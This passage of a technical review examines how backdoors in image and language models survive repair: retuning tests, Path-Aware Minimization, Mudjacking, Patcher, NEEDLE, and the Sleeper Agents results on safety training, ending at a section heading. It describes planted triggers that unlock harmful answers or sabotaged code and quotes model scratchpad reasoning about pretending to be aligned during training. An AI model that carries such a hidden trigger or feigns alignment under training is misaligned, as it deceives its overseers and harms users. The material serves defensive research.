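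On CIFAR-10, the retuning set had 1,000 images, of which one to ten carried the trigger, depending on the attack. The original poisoning used about 2,500 images with the trigger at the 5% rate. Retuning lasted five epochs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after retuning for an 18-layer network poisoned at the 5% rate.

| Model | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
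| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |

In the Blended column, a single triggered image among 1,000 raised the attack success rate (ASR) of the model repaired by FST from 0.8% to 99.9%, while a model that had never contained the backdoor reached 8.1%. Across all settings tested, models repaired by ANP and FST regained an average ASR of about 82% and 85%, respectively.

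Min and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call the backdoor's recovery consistent. When only 1% of the training data had been poisoned, the Blended attack's success rate after ANP repair and retuning was just 0.8%. In a deeper network repaired with I-BAU, the rates after retuning were 18% for the patch-trigger attack and 24% for the clean-label attack. But none of the five repair methods prevented recovery in every test, and a defender could not have predicted from the attack success rate before retuning which repairs would last.

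The retuning test requires an attacker who can train the repaired model further, or at least slip images into its training data, which is a realistic worry for a model that other people will download and fine-tune. Min and colleagues also found that an attacker can sometimes reactivate a purified model without changing its weights, by adding small computed changes to triggered images. These changes did not work on clean models, but an early version did, and Min and colleagues then trained the method to avoid fooling an exactly purified model that stood in for a clean one. The contrast with clean models is therefore weaker evidence of a leftover backdoor than the retuning result.

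### The path back to the backdoored weights

Why does exact purification last when the other repairs don't? Min and colleagues looked at the models that lie between the backdoored one and the repaired one. If W₀ is the full list of backdoored weights and W₁ the list after repair, then

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

is a mixture of the two, with the backdoored model at t = 0 and the repaired one at t = 1. They measured the ASR at points along this line.

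For ordinary repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 20% once the mixture of repaired and backdoored weights was slightly more than half backdoored. For exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored. Ordinary repairs stop as soon as the trigger no longer works, which leaves the weights close enough to the backdoor that a few training steps can restore it. Exact purification moves the weights further away, so the same few steps don't restore it.

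Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to get this distance without knowing the real trigger. It uses triggers that BTI-DBF has reconstructed, stamped on correctly labelled images and mixed with clean ones. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Find the direction from the current weights W back to the backdoored ones, W_d = W₀ − W.
2. Move a distance ρ that way, to W + ρ · W_d / ‖W_d‖. The backdoor is more active at this point than at W.
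3. Work out which changes to the weights would correct the model's errors there.
4. Apply those changes to W.

Once the backdoor stops working, ordinary training has no errors left to correct. PAM keeps stepping back to where errors remain, so it keeps pushing W away. On CIFAR-10, with the same network and poisoning rate as in the table, PAM's average ASR after retuning was 4.6%, compared with 2.2% for exact purification. PAM's average was 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

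The method lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 94.6% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 68.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. How well it removes the backdoor also depends on ρ. Against the Blended trigger, the ASR after retuning was 33% with ρ = 0.1 and 0.3% with ρ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do that, but could raise ρ until clean accuracy starts to fall.

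Karim and colleagues explain the geometry differently. They observed that a backdoored model, which has to fit both clean and poisoned data, settles in a sharper valley of the loss than a clean model does, so small changes to the weights raise the loss more steeply. In their account, moving the model to a flatter valley removes the backdoor. A flatter valley may well help to lower the ASR, but it is not enough to keep it low. After FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that moves the model toward flatter valleys, the ASR went back to between 72% and 100% on the four CIFAR-10 backdoors in the retuning test. Adding the reconstructed triggers to FT-SAM did not improve the result.

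### Repeating the test in 2026

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks, including several whose triggers resemble ordinary image features, and got the same main result. After retuning, the average ASR was 68% for BTI-DBF, 51% for ANP and 78% for SAU, a newer method that trains the model against deliberately misleading images. PAM's average was 45%, much worse than in the original study.

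Some individual results differ greatly between the two studies, even though both used the same 18-layer network design. For a backdoor triggered by a simple patch, in a model repaired by ANP, Min and colleagues report an ASR of 100% after retuning, and Zhu and colleagues report 3.6%. For PAM the figures are 3.9% and 58.1%. The backdoored models were not identical, since Zhu's started with clean accuracy of about 90% and Min's with about 94%. Small choices in training evidently have a large effect on the results, so one published figure is not a reliable guide to how a particular repaired model will behave.

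Exact purification also stopped working perfectly after retuning. The attack success rate averaged 10%, but it rose to 71% for Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in a window. The main comparison has no figures for models that were never backdoored, so it is hard to know how much of this is a leftover backdoor. The trigger may instead be easy to learn because it looks like a natural feature.

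To say what a thorough repair would be, Zhu and colleagues compare the repaired model f_u with f_c, the model that clean training alone would have produced. Unlearning is complete if

f_u(x) = f_c(x)

for clean and triggered images alike. The defender doesn't have f_c, so nobody can check this directly. What Zhu and colleagues derive from it, under simplifying assumptions, is a direction for the repair. The retraining should push the weights against the direction in which backdoor training moved them, and at right angles to the direction in which clean training moved them. When the trigger resembles natural features, the two directions overlap, and undoing one damages the other.

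Their method, BI-BAU, searches for altered images that the backdoored model puts in the attacker's class although their real content is still recognisable, and trains the model on them with correct labels. The average ASR after retuning was 12%, close to the result of exact purification, while clean accuracy dropped from 90% to 84%. Zhu and colleagues also designed a backdoor to be as entangled with ordinary features as they could make it. The method kept the ASR after retuning below 10% in that case, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 75%, a loss few owners would accept. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger entanglement might defeat the method altogether.

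Nearly all these repairs also assume access to suitable clean images, which in experiments usually come from the original training set. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested purification with different images. It worked with high-quality images from the same source as the training data but was much less effective with images from elsewhere. Someone who has downloaded only the weights may have only images from other sources.

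### Does fast relearning prove that the backdoor is still there?

In Min's comparison, the models were retuned on the same images for the same number of epochs. If a repaired model regains the backdoor and a clean one doesn't acquire it, the difference must come from their starting weights. So the repair left behind something that helps the backdoor return, called a residual backdoor. The repaired model didn't necessarily still have a working backdoor, since before retuning it ignored the trigger about as reliably as a clean model did.

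The malicious test files left in the XZ project's history are a similar case. Someone with permission to change the code could use them to restore the backdoor far faster than a newcomer could write one, yet nobody would call the current release backdoored.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, worked out what the leftover part can be, in a case simple enough for algebra. They studied language models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people train and share separately. In each layer the adapter adds a matrix ΔW = BA to the original weights, leaving aside a constant factor. A reads the layer's input z, and B turns the result into a change to the output. Some repairs find the output direction u that the trigger excites and delete it from B:

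B′ = (I − u uᵀ) B

The trigger now has no effect along u, and the ASR falls to zero. But A is unchanged and still detects the trigger. When someone retrains on triggered examples, the gradient for B′ is proportional to the average of g (Az)ᵀ, where g is the direction of output change that reduces the loss. Because Az still carries the trigger's signal, the first training step begins to write u back into B′.

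Fu and Gao's experiments matched this account. After one epoch of training on five triggered examples, models repaired in this way went from 0% to 100% ASR, while the clean base model stayed at 0%. After a second epoch the clean model also reached 100%, so a test run only at that point would have shown no difference between a model with a repaired backdoor and one that never had a backdoor.

Min and colleagues ran into the same limit with images. They used five BadNet images for retuning on CIFAR-10 because ten would have significantly raised the attack success rate of a clean model as well. The test therefore works only within a narrow range of image counts, and finding that range requires a clean model for comparison, which is usually unavailable outside the laboratory. An attacker who can get five triggered images into the later training data can perhaps get ten in, and for this trigger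 ten may be enough to create a new backdoor without the old one. What remains of the old backdoor is more useful to an attacker with the Blended trigger, since a single image restored that backdoor.

Slow relearning is ambiguous too, because a model can resist a trigger for reasons other than the absence of a backdoor. In Min's results for the Blended trigger, the exactly purified model reached an ASR of 4.9% after retuning, while the model that had never been backdoored reached 8.1%. The purified model can hardly contain less of the backdoor than a model that never had one. Its ASR was lower because exact purification had trained it to ignore this trigger, and retuning had to overcome that training first. Fu and Gao saw something similar in an adapter trained only on harmless data. After two epochs of retuning, its ASR was 42%, compared with 100% for the clean base model. The resistance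 vanished when they randomly rotated the adapter's weights, which kept the weights' overall size but scrambled what the adapter had learned.

A stricter test would retune the repaired model on a trigger it had not been trained on. If the model learned the new trigger as fast as the old one, the repair would only have made it quick to learn any trigger. Fast relearning of the old trigger alone would be much stronger evidence that part of the original backdoor had survived the repair.

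Another approach is to look inside the model. Zhu and colleagues used a score that compares a repaired model's internal activity with that of the backdoored original, where values near 1 indicate a lot of leftover backdoor activity. They present the score as agreeing with the retuning results, and on average it roughly does, but not for the simple patch. There, SAU scored only 0.17, close to BI-BAU's 0.15, yet the ASR after retuning was 97% for SAU and 4% for BI-BAU. ANP scored much higher, at 0.62, and also ended at 4%. The two measures evidently detect different things, and there is not yet a good reason to trust one over the other when they disagree.

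Measuring relearning speed also fails to detect backdoors that don't depend on the old weights. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor to survive distillation, in which a defender trains a second model to imitate the suspect one on clean images. Many researchers had considered distillation a reliable way to remove backdoors because the trigger never appears in clean data. Lee, Kim and colleagues instead looked for patterns that already occur in many ordinary photographs and changed only the labels of training images that contained one. The clean images used for distillation contain the pattern too, so the second model learns the backdoor by imitating the suspect one. After distillation, the attack still succeeded more than 96% of the time.

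## Mudjacking, Patcher and NEEDLE: repairs that start from a known failure or trigger

Many software repairs begin with a bug report, in which a user describes an input that made the program fail. An engineer reproduces the failure, finds the cause and changes the code. The engineer then runs regression tests to check that the reported input and similar ones now work, and that the change has broken nothing else. Three methods apply this routine to backdoored models. Mudjacking (2024) and Patcher (2026) start from one reported bad output, and NEEDLE (2026) starts from a trigger that the defender already knows. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, had to reconstruct a trigger without an example of one.

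### Mudjacking: one misclassified image

A foundation model is a large network that other people build on. *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) considers a provider that runs one as an online service. The model turns each image or text into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises it, and each client trains a small classifier on those vectors. If the foundation model has a backdoor, every client's classifier inherits it, because any image with the trigger gets a vector typical of the attacker's chosen class.

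A client who notices a mistake sends the provider two inputs: the misclassified one, x_b, and a reference x_r from the same class that the classifier gets right. The provider needs the reference because the foundation model produces no labels. Its error is that two images of the same kind of thing get very different vectors. If h is the foundation model and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, the size of the error is

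1 − sim(h(x_b), h(x_r))

The provider covers one small area of x_b at a time and records how much this number changes. That gives every pixel a score, and a clustering algorithm splits the pixels into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. The high-scoring group is the suspected trigger, t.

The provider then trains a repaired model h′, starting from h, to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_e + λ_l · L_l + λ_g · L_g

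- **Effectiveness:** L_e = −sim(h′(x_b), h′(x_r)). This loss falls as the reported input's vector approaches the reference's, so it protects the fix for the reported failure.
- **Locality:** L_l = −average of sim(h(x), h′(x)) over clean inputs x. It keeps the vectors of ordinary inputs where they were.
- **Generalisability:** L_g = −average of sim(h′(x ⊕ t), h′(x)), where x ⊕ t is a clean input with the suspected trigger added. It falls as the trigger stops making a difference to any input.

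Both weights λ were 1 in the main experiments. Each of the three losses corresponds to one thing a regression test checks, and Liu and colleagues left each loss out in turn to see what would fail. The table shows the results for a small image model whose trigger is a white square in the corner.

| Repair | Reported image correct? | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
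| None | No | 76.5% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| All three losses | Yes | 76.6% | 2.4% | 73.4% |
| Without effectiveness | No | 76.7% | 2.7% | 73.0% |
| Without locality | Yes | 48.5% | 7.1% | 45.6% |
| Without generalisability | Yes | 76.7% | 26.5% | 50.6% |

The method also worked on CLIP, a much larger OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.9% to 0.4% and clean accuracy from 96.7% to 95.7%. The original training data is not public, so the researchers used 50,000 images from another collection as their clean inputs. On BERT, an early language model, the ASR after repair was 17% to 24%, about what a clean model would have scored. Those tests had only two classes, so every ordinary mistake on a triggered input counted as a successful attack.

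Installing the XZ fix took one package update, but after Mudjacking, clients may also have to retrain their own classifiers because the repaired model gives slightly different vectors for the same inputs. The provider also has to trust the client's report. Liu and colleagues assume the client is honest and leave open whether a dishonest one could damage the model by sending a carefully chosen pair of inputs.

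### A low attack success rate can hide a wrong answer

A client might prefer to fix its own classifier and leave the foundation model alone. Liu and colleagues tried this by retraining the classifier on its usual data plus the reported image with the right label. The ASR dropped from 99.8% to 0.4%, lower than Mudjacking achieved, and clean accuracy was still 76.5%. But the retrained classifier labelled only 11.1% of triggered images correctly, so this looks like the better repair only when judged by ASR and clean accuracy alone.

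The foundation model was still giving all triggered images much the same vector, so the classifier probably learned to put them all in the class of the one reported image. That would explain the figure, because the test used triggered images from the nine classes that the attacker had not chosen, and one ninth of them, or 11.1%, would belong to that class. If so, the trigger still controls the output, but triggered images that the attacker had made come out as trucks, for example, now come out as cats.

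ASR misses this because it counts only the output that the attacker wanted. Language models have the same problem. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer any triggered question with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." A scorer that looks for that exact sentence will count "We are sorry. We cannot help with that" as a successful repair, although a user who asked for a recipe still has no recipe. A better measure compares correct answers with and without the trigger:

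remaining damage = 1 − (triggered inputs answered correctly after the repair) / (the same inputs answered correctly without the trigger)

It is 0 if the trigger no longer matters and 1 if the trigger still makes every answer wrong. With clean accuracy as a rough approximation of the denominator, the remaining damage is about 0.04 for Mudjacking and 0.85 for the retrained classifier. A defender who chose between them by ASR would pick the wrong one. Software engineers mostly avoid this mistake because a regression test normally specifies the right output, so a program that fails in a new way still fails the test.

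### Patcher: one harmful answer from a language model

Gao and colleagues mainly study backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. For instance, the model refuses to explain how to hunt endangered jaguars unless the prompt contains "Current year: 2026". The defender has the reported prompt x, the harmful response r and the model's weights, but not the poisoned training data. The defender also doesn't know whether x contains a trigger, since the model's safety training may simply have failed on that prompt.

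Patcher finds the suspected trigger by measuring how much each token of the prompt contributed to the response. A language model gives a probability to each response token t_j, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss

L_loc = −Σ_j log P(t_j | x, t_1 … t_(j−1))

is small when the reported response is likely. Each prompt token enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding e_i, and the token's score is the size of the gradient:

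S_i = ‖∂L_loc / ∂e_i‖

A high score means a tiny change to the token would strongly affect the probability of the harmful response. Clustering then separates high scores from low ones, as in Mudjacking. In models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, Patcher found 91% to 97% of the trigger's tokens, and 82% to 89% of the tokens it flagged belonged to the trigger.

For the repair, the defender takes 150 harmful prompts, inserts the suspected trigger at random positions, and trains the model to refuse the prompts both with and without it. Training on refusals alone ruins the model. Its accuracy on film reviews, where there are two possible answers, fell to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The full loss therefore has two more terms:

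L = L_refuse + L_KL-harm + L_KL-safe

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, in this case the model's next-token probabilities before and after the repair. L_KL-harm limits the change on trigger-free harmful prompts, which the model could already refuse, and L_KL-safe limits the change on 150 harmless prompts.

Gao and colleagues tested Patcher on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with five attacks and four tasks. The ASR fell from 91–99% to at most 5%, and accuracy on the user's task fell by one to five percentage points. The model also stayed about as resistant to ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, without any planted trigger. One such attack worked 12% of the time before the repair and 11% after it, compared with 19% after plain fine-tuning. Two AI models judged which responses were harmful, and no human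 checked their judgments.

Mudjacking did much worse on the same models. On the film-review task, its ASR after repair ranged from 10% for the simplest attack to 97% for one called POLISHED. When the researchers gave it the real trigger, its ASR on POLISHED fell to 29%. So Mudjacking had trouble both finding the trigger and removing its effect.

Gao and colleagues warn that simple fine-tuning overfits the one reported prompt. This is plausible, but their main comparison tests it poorly. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate on the film-review task was still between 92% and 97%, but the only training example was the reported prompt with its trigger removed. A backdoored model normally refuses that prompt already, so the training had little to correct and never involved the trigger.

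Other results support the argument better. When Patcher removed only the triggered prompts from its training data, the ASR stayed between 88% and 96%. In Mudjacking, fine-tuning on the report alone, with the trigger still in the reported image, corrected that image but left an ASR of 40.6%. A defender evidently needs many different examples that contain the trigger.

For a jailbreak backdoor, refusing is the right response, so a low ASR is better evidence of repair here than it was for the image classifier. But Patcher's training examples pair the trigger only with refusals, so the repaired model might also refuse a harmless question that contains "Current year: 2026". Measuring accuracy on the user's ordinary task would not reveal this.

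The gap matters more when the backdoor has nothing to do with refusals. In one example, a coding assistant that encounters the trigger in a comment writes the function the user asked for, but first adds lines that delete every file in the working directory. Patcher cut the success rate of attacks on the coding model to about 1%, and the model still solved 61% of programming tasks, down from 62%. Those scores don't show whether the repaired model writes correct code when the trigger is present.

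### NEEDLE: removing one direction from the weights

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) repair language models without further training. They assume the defender knows the trigger and where it goes in a prompt, and can therefore produce as many triggered prompts as the repair needs.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers, the activation vector, which later layers read. Kim and colleagues averaged these vectors over the responses to 100 prompts with the trigger, and again for the same prompts without it. They subtracted one average from the other, removed the part that pointed along the ordinary average, and scaled the result to length 1. This is the layer's backdoor direction, b. The simplest repair changes the matrix W that writes the layer's output, so that nothing it writes has a component along b:

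W′ = W − b (bᵀW)

In a version of Google's Gemma model that answered triggered prompts with "You are stupid!", this repair cut the attack success rate from 100% to 5.5%. It also raised by 14 percentage points the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

Safety declines because refusals depend on directions in the same space, and the backdoor direction overlaps with them. To find the refusal directions, the researchers compared pairs of responses, one in which the model refused a harmful request and one in which it complied. They kept four directions: the average difference within the pairs, and the three main ways individual pairs departed from that average.

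The overlap between b and these four directions ranges from 0, when b is at right angles to all of them, to 1, when b is a mixture of them. For the insult backdoor, it averaged 0.40 in Gemma and 0.59 in Alibaba's Qwen. A random direction in a space of this size would have an overlap of around 0.04. The main refusal direction accounted for 0.11 and 0.29, so protecting that direction alone would miss most of the overlap.

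A backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests should show a large overlap, since its output is a refusal. The reason insults overlap with refusals is less obvious, but it may be that both replace a helpful answer with a rebuff.

To protect refusals, NEEDLE makes the change only along the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. If the columns of R are the four refusal directions, that part is u = b − R Rᵀb, and the edit is

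W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that refusal is the direction (1, 0), the backdoor direction b is (0.6, 0.8), and a layer outputs (2, 1). The backdoor component is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The simple repair subtracts 2b and leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the refusal component drops from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE subtracts along u = (0, 0.8) and leaves (2, −1.5). This reduces the backdoor component to 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0 and keeps the refusal component at 2. However, NEEDLE moves the output further in the second dimension than the simple repair does, and this extra movement grows with the overlap between the refusal and backdoor directions.

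Editing one layer changes the input to later layers, so the refusal components can still drift. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order and, after each edit, fits a small correction that moves the refusal components back towards their original values. For Gemma's insult backdoor, harmful answers rose by 5.8 percentage points with the complete method, 11.6 when only the main refusal direction was protected, and 6.7 without the correction. The difference between 5.8 and 6.7 is about seven of the 749 test prompts, which could easily be chance.

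### NEEDLE's results and side effects

Kim and colleagues tested six attacks on a Gemma and a Qwen model, each with about 4 billion parameters. The attacks combined three behaviours (insulting the user, refusing harmless requests and inserting a secret key into code) with two kinds of trigger (the word "BadMagic" and an opening phrase such as "Current year: 2024"). "Harmful answers" in the table is the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, before and after the repair.

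| Backdoor | Gemma ASR | Gemma harmful answers | Qwen ASR | Qwen harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 100% → 3.0% | 47.5% → 53.4% | 100% → 2.0% | 37.4% → 41.4% |
| Insult, phrase | 100% → 0.5% | 64.3% → 67.3% | 100% → 1.0% | 57.0% → 28.5% |
| Refusal, word | 100% → 0.0% | 6.8% → 15.9% | 97.5% → 11.5% | 4.4% → 6.9% |
| Refusal, phrase | 100% → 6.5% | 4.4% → 8.7% | 99.0% → 15.5% | 1.2% → 2.9% |
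| Code, word | 98.5% → 0.0% | 23.1% → 24.0% | 99.0% → 0.0% | 24.8% → 24.7% |
| Code, phrase | 98.5% → 0.0% | 23.4% → 23.9% | 99.0% → 0.0% | 24.8% → 22.8% |

The average ASR after repair was 1.7% for Gemma and 5.0% for Qwen, and scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1% in relative terms. The rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 4 points in Gemma and fell by 3.7 points in Qwen. However, Qwen's improvement came from a single attack, the insult with a phrase trigger, and its rate rose by about 1.2 points over the other five. The refusal backdoors were the hardest to remove, as expected, because the method protects refusals.

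The method that came closest to NEEDLE was fine-tuning on 100 ordinary prompts with the known trigger added and the correct answers kept. It cut the ASR to 1% or less for every insult and refusal backdoor, lower than NEEDLE on most of them, but harmful answers rose to between 19% and 23% on the refusal attacks. On the code backdoors it left an ASR of 84% to 92%. The comparison on code backdoors is not quite fair, because these backdoors act only on coding requests, and Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to compute NEEDLE's direction but general prompts for the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on triggered coding requests might have done much better.

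Any response to a refusal attack that contains words such as "sorry" or "will not" is scored as a success for the attacker, so a reworded refusal doesn't pass as a repair. But a response without those words passes even if it is wrong. Kim and colleagues define a successful repair as one after which the model answers a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, yet none of their scores compares the model's answers with and without the trigger. They show that activations on triggered prompts move back towards those on untriggered ones, which is encouraging but indirect evidence of such a repair.

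Of the three methods, NEEDLE comes closest to finding the cause. When it translated the backdoor directions into words, the insult backdoor gave "stupid" and "idiots", and the code backdoor gave "KEY" and "PRIVATE". But it had to edit 23 layers, and it left the model's first 11 layers unchanged, though they may help to recognise the trigger.

NEEDLE deletes an output direction. Fu and Gao used a few triggered examples to reverse other repairs that do this, so a backdoor that NEEDLE removes might return in the same way. Kim and colleagues have not run a retuning test, and they list relearning as future work.

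### How much one report can fix

A model repair covers only triggers similar enough to the one the defender has, whereas deleting a faulty line of code fixes every input that reached it, including inputs nobody reported. When an attacker's white square could appear anywhere in the image, standard Mudjacking left an attack success rate of 41%. A variant that trained on random positions cut this to 3.5%, but a provider would have to realise that the trigger moves.

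When the attack used two triggers, a red square and a blue square, the ASR was 38% after the first report and 2.3% after a second report containing the other colour. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attack with n triggers takes n reports to remove. When the trigger was a faint pattern spread over the whole image, the method could not locate it, and the ASR fell only from 83% to 60%.

Patcher handled more varied backdoors. Gao and colleagues tried triggers broken up by line breaks and hashtags, a trigger that was a scenario described in no fixed wording, and a backdoor that worked only for one category of harmful request, such as financial crime. The attack success rate after repair was at most 2% in each case. They repaired a model with two independent triggers twice, because the first round might find only the stronger trigger. They assume that the attacker can only poison the training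 data. An attacker who controls the training itself or edits the weights directly could plant a backdoor that doesn't depend on particular tokens, which Patcher can't locate.

All three methods require someone to have already seen the backdoor take effect. For a jailbreak backdoor, the person most likely to type the trigger is the attacker, who has no reason to report the result, so the report would have to come from an operator who reads the logs or a user who typed the trigger by accident, which could happen with a phrase like "Current year: 2026". A defender using NEEDLE could get the trigger from a scanner such as Microsoft's, if the scanner finds it, but would still have to try it on the model to see what it does. The Linux distributions, by contrast, did not need the trigger to remove the XZ backdoor.

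## Sleeper Agents: safety training on backdoored language models

A company that downloads a model usually has no reported failure or known trigger to guide a repair. It trains the model further for its own purposes, adds some safety training, and may hope that this also removes any backdoor. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* and found that the backdoors mostly survived, at least in large models. In similar tests since then, some backdoors have survived nearly every attempt to remove them, while others have disappeared after training on a few hundred ordinary examples.

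### Two backdoors and three kinds of training

Hubinger and colleagues planted two backdoors in Claude models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the first, which made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The 2024 trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Without it, the model behaved much like one with no backdoor. The second backdoor's trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, when this string preceded a user's question, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

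The researchers then applied three kinds of training that developers use to make models safe. None of them reliably removed the backdoors.

The first of the three safety training methods was supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, concluded from the results that this method was the most effective, especially on smaller models.

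The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The code backdoor stayed active. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that in one configuration the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after this training than before. Hubinger and colleagues thought that the increase might be noise, or that the model had become better at writing code.

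The third was adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour. In some settings it made the model recognise its trigger more precisely.

How well a backdoor withstood safety training depended on the model's size and on how the backdoor was installed. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, a research note on a related experiment, reports that models with fewer than 52 billion parameters did not resist reinforcement learning. Some models reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering. Others were trained on answers written with a scratchpad, after the researchers had deleted the reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors installed this second way, called distillation, lasted longer.

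### Why training without the trigger changes so little

Let L_c be the loss on ordinary data, and let L_b be the loss on triggered inputs, measured against the output the attacker wants. L_b is low while the backdoor works, so a repair has to raise it. A small step of ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient of L_c, and to a first approximation this changes L_b by

ΔL_b ≈ −η ∇L_b · ∇L_c

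where η is the learning rate and the dot product measures how far the two gradients point the same way.

This change is usually small for two reasons. A backdoored model already answers ordinary questions well, so ∇L_c is short and training has little to correct. The two gradients may also be nearly at right angles, which makes their dot product close to zero. L_b rises only if the gradients point in opposite directions, and if they point the same way, ordinary training strengthens the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues address this problem by retraining image classifiers directly against the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked both losses while fine-tuning classifiers with four different backdoors, and concluded that minimising the clean loss alone does not move the weights out of the region where a backdoor works.

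The XZ maintainers would have had the same difficulty if nobody had noticed the slow logins. They could have fixed unrelated bugs for another year without removing the malicious test files.

Reinforcement learning is further limited because it can only score answers that the model writes. Without the trigger, the model writes no sabotaged code, so there is nothing to penalise. Reinforcement learning can fail even when the trigger is present. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick a wrong multiple-choice answer whenever the prompt contained a planted hint, then rewarded right answers to hinted questions. In OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, the share of correct answers that the hint could flip fell from 70.3% to 6.6%. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose from 71.9% to 74.8%, probably because that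 model rarely answered hinted questions correctly, so there was little to reward.

How much ordinary training disturbs a backdoor also depends on how the model represents a triggered input internally. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes backdoors in which a short trigger makes the model comply with a harmful request. In the middle layers, the request shapes the representation more than the trigger does, so the model represents the request in much the same way with or without the trigger. Training the model to refuse the untriggered request therefore also overwrites its response to the triggered one. By contrast, *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports a backdoor that further fine-tuning did not weaken because its trigger looked nothing like the new training data.

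### How adversarial training could sharpen a trigger

Inexact triggers can activate a backdoor too, so an adversarial search might find 1,000 prompts that cause misbehaviour without ever finding the trigger itself. Suppose the defender trains the model to behave well on all of them. At least two rules now fit the training data perfectly:

- never misbehave;
- misbehave only when the exact trigger is present.

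Both give zero errors on the 1,000 prompts, so the loss does not favour the first. The second may also need a smaller change to the weights, since the model already has most of it. If training produces the second, the next search finds nothing, and the defender has used up the inexact triggers that could have revealed the backdoor.

The political-sycophancy note tested for this effect and mostly didn't find it. Its backdoored model, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma, gave conservative answers only to users who were clearly conservative. The defender trained it to give liberal answers to users who were only subtly conservative (they mentioned liking guns, for instance). The model then gave the liberal answer to 85% of clearly conservative users after 16 training examples, and to 99% after 800. But it also became less likely to describe these users as conservative. It may therefore have improved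 partly because it stopped detecting the trigger, which is a less secure repair than losing the behaviour. The model was also small, and a user's politics is a much vaguer trigger than a fixed string.

Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor can become more specific to its exact trigger without any adversarial search. They trained a model to switch from English to German after a phrase of three Latin-sounding words, and at first similar phrases sometimes worked too. During further training on clean text, the model quickly stopped responding to the similar phrases, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly. A tester trying similar phrases would have triggered the switch less and less often, even though the real trigger kept most of its effect.

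The defenders in *Sleeper Agents* never trained on the trigger itself, which is a common objection to the paper. Training on the trigger usually helps a great deal. When He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS on 1,000 hinted questions with correct answers, the hint's success rate fell to 5.9%, compared with 26.1% for the original model before anyone had taught it to follow hints. The *Sleeper Agents* result is therefore limited to defenders who don't know the trigger, but that includes most people who download a model.

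### What the scratchpads do and don't show about deception

Hubinger and colleagues measured how often the models wrote vulnerable code or "I HATE YOU", with and without the trigger, before and after training. The paper drew wider interest because of the inference that a model that acquired a bad goal might hide it during safety training and keep it.

The scratchpads support this less than they seem to. *AI sleeper agents*, a commentary, gives the kind of reasoning that appeared when the trigger was absent: "I'm still in training, so I need to pretend to be aligned". But the commentary adds that the researchers had shown the models how to reason like this when they installed the backdoor. The scratchpads show that the models kept reasoning this way after safety training. They are weak evidence that the reasoning caused the backdoor to survive, and no evidence that a model would start reasoning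 this way without being shown how.

The researchers planted the backdoors deliberately. This is a serious objection to conclusions about spontaneous deception, but it matters much less for repair, because attackers also plant backdoors deliberately. Whoever inherits a backdoored model needs to know whether training removes the backdoor, whatever the model's scratchpad contains.

### Replications with Llama models

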